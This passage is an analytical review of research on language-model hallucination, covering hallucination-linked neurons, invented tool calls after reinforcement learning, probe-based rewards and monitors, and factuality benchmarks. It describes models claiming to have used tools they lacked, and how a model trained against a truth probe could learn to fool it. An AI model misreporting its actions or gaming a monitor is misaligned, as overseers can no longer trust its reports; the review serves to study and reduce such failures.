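| Mistral-Small-24B | 61% → 81% | 53% → 70% | 57% → 87% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% → 77% | 56% → 71% | 57% → 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% → 84% | 62% → 72% | 58% → 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% → 70% | 53% → 66% | 51% → 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68% → 83% | 67% → 74% | 70% → 97% |

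A classifier trained only on general trivia worked fairly well on biomedical questions, and usually very well on invented things such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. On invented things, a classifier using its H-Neurons did worse than both one using random neurons and guessing, which the paper doesn't mention when it summarizes the results as "strong generalization".

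To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0, which silences them, to 3. They measured whether the models:

- answered questions with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers;
- followed false information in the prompt, such as a false claim about Marie Curie;
- dropped a right answer when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?";
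- obeyed harmful instructions disguised to get past safety training.

All four behaviors generally became more common as the scaling factor rose, though not steadily in every model. Gemma-3-4B, for example, first became more likely to give in to a doubting user and then less likely. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of scaling, raising the factor from 0 to 3 adds roughly 9 points for the smaller models and 7 for the larger ones.

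Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it. The experiment supports a link between the two, because neurons that only stored wrong facts should not affect whether the model obeys harmful instructions. But the second test is a doubtful measure of over-compliance. The prompt contains a text and an instruction to answer from it, so a model that follows the text may be doing what the user wants. A comparison with scaling the same number of random neurons would also help, because disturbing a model in any way might weaken its safety training.

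The neurons seem to originate in pretraining. Classifiers trained on the chat models also distinguished right from wrong answers in all six corresponding base models, on all three sets of real questions. Fine-tuning had also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. In Mistral-Small, they ranked on average among the 3% that changed least. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' argument that hallucination begins in pretraining. But "over-compliance" is then an awkward name, because a base model only continues text and has not been trained to please users. The neurons may instead encode a tendency to produce a plausible continuation, which fine-tuning then turned into a tendency to give people what they ask for.

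The results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves this tendency mostly intact. Gao and colleagues report that simply turning the neurons down or up doesn't control hallucination well enough, and that it is hard to reduce hallucination without making the model less helpful.

### Features that unclear input activates

A model can also go wrong before it assesses what it knows, by finding meaning in its input that isn't there. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) tests an extreme case, in which a vision model receives 1.3 million images of pure random noise. A sparse autoencoder trained on the resulting activations still found many features that matched recognisable categories of real images. Some of these features could make the model classify unrelated photographs as belonging to the matching category.

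They then cut real images and text into pieces of different sizes and scrambled the pieces. The smaller the pieces, the more features became active, especially in the middle layers. One intuitive explanation is that confusing input leads the model to represent many interpretations at once. Another is that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may need more features to reconstruct unfamiliar activations, even if the model itself is not using more concepts.

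In a separate test that connects these features to hallucination, Suresh and colleagues had a small Gemma model summarise long texts and scored how far each summary departed from its source. They report that they could reliably predict this score from the features that were active while the model read the prompt. The prediction is useful as a warning because it is available before the model writes anything. But this correlation doesn't show that the features cause hallucination, since they may only reflect that some texts are harder to summarise.

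The study also covers only some hallucinations. The question "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" is clear, but the model doesn't know the date. The finding is more relevant to garbled or incomplete questions, such as the one about "PGGB", where a model may settle on an interpretation that the text doesn't support. In such cases, asking what the user meant would help more than a longer chain of thought or an answer of "I don't know".

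### Tools that don't exist

Chatbots increasingly use tools, which are programs that look up the weather, search a database or send a message. A model can invent a tool just as it can invent a birthday. When someone asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use get_restaurant_address, a tool it didn't have, the model claimed to have used it and gave the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

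Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, built a test for this, SimpleToolHalluBench. They chose 296 tools and wrote two requests for each that nobody could fulfil without it. In one condition the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both is to point out that the tool is missing. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses and counted a hallucination if the model invented a tool, used the irrelevant one or made up an answer.

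They first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to think and then call tools, on synthetic tasks that rewarded only the outcome. The model became better at the tasks but far worse at detecting that a tool was missing. They then trained the original model only on grade-school mathematics. Invented tool use again rose steadily in both conditions, although this training involved no tools. The paper plots this rise but does not state its size. The usually quoted rise from 35% to 90% comes from the training with tools.

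| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool training without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool training with thinking | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

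Yin and colleagues argue from the second and third rows that the reasoning step, rather than reinforcement learning in general, causes the increase in hallucination. The versions with and without thinking used the same data, reward and settings, but the version without thinking learned much less, gaining 0.06 in reward compared with 0.23. Some of the difference in hallucination may therefore come from how thoroughly each model learned to call tools. Comparing the two at points in training where they had earned the same reward would distinguish between these explanations.

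The training tasks may be another cause. Each task came with the tools needed to solve it, so training never included a case where the right action was to call no tool, and a model that always called one would have done well. The mathematics result is harder to explain this way, but GSM8K problems also always have an answer, and a model may learn from them that every request can be fulfilled.

General damage from training is a less likely cause. Scores on two tests of following instructions fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and the score on an independent test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Reasoning versions of other models also invented tools more often than the ordinary versions, but the difference varied widely. With no tools available, the rate was 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6% for R1. Switching on thinking in Qwen3-8B raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four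 questions.

Yin and colleagues then compared the mathematics-trained model with the original, layer by layer, using a similarity score that is 1 when two models represent a set of inputs identically. The score stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on the tool questions. They suggest that training on mathematics preserved the processing that mathematics requires but disturbed the way the model processes requests for tools.

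That hypothesis is reasonable, but another result in the same paper counts against treating the disturbance as the cause. In the model trained on tools, the score fell only to about 0.86–0.88 in the early layers, and it fell nearly as much for mathematics problems as for tool tasks. Yet this model invented tools on 90% of requests when none were available. A smaller shift therefore accompanied a very high hallucination rate, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the sets of tool questions differ.

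The difference between right and hallucinated responses appeared later, in the residual stream from layer 20 onwards. A linear classifier could tell the two apart there with at least 64% accuracy, compared with about 52–54% when it read the separate outputs of the attention and feedforward parts. Judging by the paper's formula, the researchers measured this accuracy on the classifier's training examples, which would inflate it. They altered no activations, so these results show where the difference becomes visible but not what produces it. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a full causal account.

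Neither of the attempted fixes worked well. An instruction not to use any tools "not explicitly provided" barely changed the hallucination rates. Yin and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one response in each pair. In the preferred responses, the model used the tool if it was available and admitted if it was missing. This removed about 34 of the 55 points that training had added to the hallucination rate in the condition without tools, but it also lost almost half of the gain in reward.

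They conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but they tested only two fixes on one model, after the damage was done, which isn't enough to establish that. Song and colleagues had more success by including unanswerable problems in the original training. The equivalent here would be to leave out the necessary tool in a tenth of the training tasks and reward the model for noticing that it's missing.

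### Using a probe as the reward

If a probe can detect whether a claim is false, developers could use it to train the model. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with Gemma-3-12B-IT in *Features as Rewards*. Checking a biography otherwise requires a person or a model with web search, which costs more. Goodfire had Gemini 2.5 do such checks once to label claims in Gemma's responses, then trained its probes on those labels.

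The system uses one probe to find names and other specific details in a response that might be false, and a second to judge whether each is a hallucination. For each hallucination, Gemma writes several possible corrections, or retractions that warn the reader the claim may be unreliable. Two more probes grade these, and the grades are the reward for reinforcement learning. The training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500. The same money would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini and web search as the judge.

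Goodfire tested the system on 999 prompts that call for long, factual responses in subjects such as biography, law and medicine. It reports 58% fewer hallucinations and no loss on standard benchmarks. Most of that reduction depends on running the probes while the model writes, and on choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections each time:

- About 10 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
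- About 35 points come from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the response, since a model that has corrected an early error doesn't go on to build on it.
- About 12.5 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves.

The trained model would produce about 10% fewer hallucinations when used without the probes. Inserting corrections also improved the untrained model's later claims by about 25%. These results are the company's own, and they are clearer evidence that the probes are useful monitors than that they are a powerful training reward.

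The model could learn to satisfy the probe instead of telling the truth, for example by changing its activations so that the probe classifies false claims as true. That would also make the probe useless as a monitor. Goodfire guards against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text that the model in training produces, so the trained model can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations.

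The other way is to write text that wrongly scores as true on the frozen copy. A vague claim might do this, as might a popular misconception that the original model had absorbed. Using a frozen copy doesn't prevent this. Goodfire's main evidence that it didn't happen is that choosing among more candidates by probe score still led to more successful corrections after training, which it wouldn't have if high scores no longer tracked the truth. The probes also worked equally well on the trained model's own activations. These results are encouraging for a short training run, but a longer one would give the model more opportunity to exploit the probes' mistakes, so a developer would need to keep checking a sample of claims against outside sources.

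### Are hallucinations knowing guesses?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* that a model that makes something up is guessing, as a student might in an exam. A student who doesn't know who negotiated a treaty could write "John Smith" and would very occasionally be right. Most students are too embarrassed to try, but models "have no shame", and training rewards lucky guesses. Alexander first wanted to call hallucinations lies, but he settled on guesses because the model has no better answer to hide. He still maintains that the model knows its answer is very unlikely to be right.

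His evidence for that last part is that researchers who look inside a model while it hallucinates find that features related to deception are active. This would be a correlation, and its meaning depends on what the features represent. A feature active during deception may also be active during fiction or role-play. Goodfire suggests that a model may sometimes be unsure whether the task calls for facts, since people often ask it to invent things. It would then be making things up without trying to mislead anyone.

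Lie detection for models is also unreliable. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites earlier work in which detectors failed to generalise from one type of lie to another, and a separate argument that strategic deception is hard to distinguish from a reflexive response. Another study on the blog tested models fine-tuned to lie. Anthropic found that asking a model whether its own statements were true worked better than probes for truth, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

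The other findings partly support the argument. Gemma's unknown-name feature is active on "Wilson Brown" and affects whether the model answers, so the model has and uses some information about its own ignorance. But the *H-Neurons* classifiers recognised false trivia answers only 70–84% of the time. If every false answer came with a clear internal signal that it was a guess, the classifiers should have done better, although a simple linear classifier could miss part of that signal.

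The most important objection comes from a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten. Brain scans can differ between true and false memories even when people are equally sure of both, so an internal difference isn't the same as knowing. Alexander appears to have replied that belief is a matter of degree, so asserting something at 99.99999% confidence and guessing at 10% are the same kind of act, separated only by social rules. That may be right as philosophy, but it weakens the original claim, because if all answers are guesses, calling hallucinations guesses doesn't show that the model can tell them from its other answers.

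The word "guess" describes an invented birthday well, especially when the model gives a different date each time, but it doesn't fit a popular misconception, because the model may treat the misconception as well established. Alexander's account of the incentive also needs a qualification, because pretraining penalises a model that puts all its confidence in one wrong date. The reward for bluffing comes mainly from later training and tests.

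### Which training each cause calls for

A false answer can have at least three causes inside a model, and each calls for a different remedy. The model may have the facts it needs but fail to combine them. It may lack a fact and have an internal signal that the fact is missing, but the signal doesn't affect the answer. Or it may lack both the fact and the signal.

Reasoning training suits errors caused by a missing inference. The best evidence for this cause still comes from model behaviour. On some questions about two scientists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the deciding facts about both but chose the wrong one until it had more time to think. The white-box studies add little here because most of them used tasks that depend on recall or on noticing a missing tool. To study reasoning errors, researchers could check that both facts are present in the activations, strengthen the neglected one, and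 see whether the answer changes.

The case for honesty training is stronger if a model has an internal signal of ignorance that doesn't affect its answer. Gemma's fine-tuning shows that this training can use a signal from pretraining, and Goodfire's probes recovered information that Gemma was not fully using. More reasoning might help a model act on the signal, but in the tool experiments, training that rewarded only successful outcomes made a model less likely to report that something was missing. *H-Neurons* suggests a way to check whether honesty training changes the underlying tendency. Researchers could train a model with a ternary reward and check whether those neurons change or the model learns to abstain without any change in them.

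Neither kind of training can help much when a name is familiar and nothing in the model signals that the particular fact is missing. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku fails in this way, and so would any model that has learned a falsehood as fact. A reward for abstaining could still make the model more cautious about whole categories, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, but the model would then withhold some dates it could have given correctly. A search tool or a database would help more, provided the model uses it even when it shows no sign of uncertainty.

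## What released models show

The dispute over whether reasoning models hallucinate more began with figures that OpenAI published in 2025. Its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, gave false answers to 33% and 48% of the questions in PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people. Earlier models such as o1 had done better. OpenAI has since replaced both o3 and o4-mini.

o3 did much better when it had the facts in front of it. Liu and colleagues picked out the 12 combinations of level and text format that models found hardest in their grid world. o3 had the lowest error rate on these, 15.5%, slightly ahead of the much newer GPT-5.5 (17.1%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (17.8%), both with thinking on. A model can evidently reason well about a flooded corridor and still invent details of someone's life. Thinking also helped a little on these hard cases. It lowered the error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from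 20.0% to 17.9%, although it made Sonnet slightly worse on the grid as a whole.

OpenAI's self-reported SimpleQA results, also from 2025, suggest that much of the problem was guessing. o4-mini gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half of the questions. Both are small reasoning models, so reasoning training does not by itself make a model guess.

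### A year of AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of hard factual questions, provides a longer record. When Jackson and colleagues introduced it in November 2025, only three models had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed its lead to a low hallucination rate, and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI models mainly to accuracy.

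Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with a score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its lead came from higher accuracy, 14 points above that of the previous leader, Grok 4. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time.

The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but gave far fewer wrong answers. In early 2026 Artificial Analysis put its accuracy at 55%, compared with 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, and its net score at 33, compared with 16. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which the table lists for several models. Carbon's figures are calculated from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

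| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, version 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, version 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave just over half as many wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro, while its knowledge barely changed. Successful honesty training should produce this pattern, but nobody outside Google can confirm that it was the cause. The DeepLearning.AI article *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving, but did not disclose its training methods or parameter count. The improvement could have come from a reward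 for abstaining, the reasoning training, or another change between the two releases.

By 5 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. In October, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Each model answers them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models' scores fell on the new set, but Fable's rose to 46. Differences between version 1 and version 1.1 scores therefore do not measure progress or decline.

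On 1 November 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The two-point gap between the Claude models could be due to chance, because with 3,000 questions the sampling error on a score like Fable's is about 3 points either way. Memorised questions are a smaller concern, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

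None of the three leaders is best for every use. Compared with Carbon, Fable gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon has a low hallucination rate, but its net score was no higher than Fable's, so it cannot have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

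A news report, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), gives a different figure for Carbon, citing a 7 November update to the benchmark. Voss describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. That description fits Argon, which has a rate of 4%, so Voss probably confused the two models. Artificial Analysis' own figure for Carbon on 1 November was 11%, which is the better one to use.

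The order at the top of the table may already have changed. By 20 November, Artificial Analysis had announced the release of three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Each model's rate covers different questions

Fable has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate is about 69%. Out of every 100 questions, it didn't answer 32 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 22 of those. Carbon's 11% is a share of the 41 questions per 100 that Carbon didn't answer correctly. The two sets of questions overlap, but Fable's excludes those that Fable answered correctly and Carbon didn't. The two rates fairly compare how often each model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, but they don't show how the models would do on the same unfamiliar questions.

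The denominator can also make a model look worse when it learns something. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable learned the answer to one on which it now abstains. Its accuracy would rise by a point with no new mistakes, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, because the same 22 wrong answers would be divided by 31 instead of 32.

This also affects Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For Fable, the gain and the loss in this example would almost cancel out, so its index score would barely reflect the new knowledge. The weights work better for Carbon. Answering a question that it now skips would raise its index score only if the answer had more than about a 58% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues had asked for the tests that developers compete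 on to penalize bluffing, and the index does this for a model like Carbon.

A model can easily have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September 2026, the lowest rate on version 1 of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, run without reasoning. A model that small can store few obscure facts, so it must have abstained on nearly everything it didn't know. Claude 4.1 Opus was listed at 0% in early 2026, but that is almost certainly a missing value. Opus answered so many questions in the launch study that it would have scored higher than 4.8 if none of its answers had been wrong.

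Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, but journalists often misread it as a share of all answers. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* correctly explains that the model's 91% is how often it makes up an answer when it doesn't know one. But Voss writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions. That number matches the rate Artificial Analysis gave for a version of Grok 4.20 in spring 2026, so the share of all questions the model got wrong must have been lower.

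These rankings are also weak evidence of how reasoning affects hallucination. Apart from the faulty zeros, the lowest hallucination rate in early 2026 was 25%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku without reasoning. A few months later it was 17%, for Grok 4.20 with reasoning. The two models come from different companies, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning. Some entries may also combine more than one model. Artificial Analysis labels one of them "Claude Fable 5" with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests a second model answered some of the questions.

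### Long answers with sources

AA-Omniscience tests short answers without web search, which is not how most people use a chatbot. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations in which the model had to cite a source for each factual claim. They wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. One is a request for five libraries in the programming language Scala that perform a particular networking task. Another language model wrote a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation had three turns. To save money, the researchers ran only 500 of the 950 conversations for each model.

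For the three subjects other than programming, a program extracted claims from the answers, found the cited sources and read them in full, including PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA and described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For programming, the researchers measured the share of responses with at least one invented package, function or installation command.

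This standard is strict because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, which puts a model that has to cite from memory at a disadvantage. The rate covers only claims that came with a source, so admissions of ignorance aren't counted. The judging program also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

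Hallucination rates were high even for leading models. Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated 60% of the time without web search and 30% with it. The rate for GPT-5.2 with thinking fell from 54% to 38% with search. But search didn't help in every subject. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal cases, and Opus's rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming.

Search helped models cite real sources much more than it helped them report those sources accurately. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28% to 6%, but the share that the source didn't support fell only from 74% to 52%. For Claude Opus, the same shares fell from 39% to 7% and from 84% to 30%. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs directly from search results, and that Claude cited encyclopedias more often, whereas GPT found research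 papers more often. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read.

Thinking had a smaller and less consistent effect than search. It lowered the average rate from 72% to 65% for GPT-5 and from 59% to 54% for GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was 76% without thinking and 77% with it. More thinking didn't always lower the rate either, for example on legal cases.

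| Reasoning effort, legal cases | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% |

Almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from turning thinking on at the lowest level. The rise at medium effort may be noise, since all the claims come from 100 conversations. Fan and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leads to longer, more detailed answers, which give a model more chances to be wrong. Opus did cite more distinct sources at high effort (1,073) than at low effort (734). But the researchers judged at most five claims from each answer, so a longer answer would not raise the measured rate unless its extra claims were less reliable than the rest. Even if the rate stayed the same, a user who reads the whole of a longer answer could still see more false claims.

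Comparing different products can easily mislead. Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.7, tested only with thinking on, hallucinated 80% and 77% of the time, more than GPT-5 with thinking off. Thinking may not be the cause, because capability also strongly affects the hallucination rate. Within the GPT-5 family, the rate fell from 85% for the smallest model to 76% for the middle one and 72% for the largest.

HalluHard also can't show whether reasoning fixes reasoning errors, because Fan and colleagues exclude them from their definition of hallucination. The errors it does measure are close to knowledge errors, which may be why access to sources helped much more than thinking did.

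### Developers' claims and harder questions

Developers' own factuality figures can look far better than these. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 family models had hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, even without web browsing. On HalluHard, GPT-5 without search had a hallucination rate of 72%. The two results are compatible because HalluHard asks about obscure material and checks the citation as well as the claim. The 1% figure alone is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles a little-known court case.

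Web search has made some older tests too easy to be informative. GPT-5-thinking with search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and an estimated 3% of the questions contain errors, so there is little room for improvement. A claim of near-perfect factual accuracy may therefore reflect the choice of test or the search engine as much as the model's training.

Fan and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out which unfamiliar questions lead models to make things up. They asked 350 short questions and did not allow long answers. Some questions were about invented artworks and research papers, and others, worded the same way, were about real but obscure ones, such as paintings in local galleries. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to make something up about the real ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure painting has left some trace in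 the training text, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one has left none. This fits the familiar-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with thinking on, especially on obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less often. Fan and colleagues propose that more effective thinking makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. The contrast could also arise without any difference in the quality of the thinking if the companies rewarded abstention differently in post-training.
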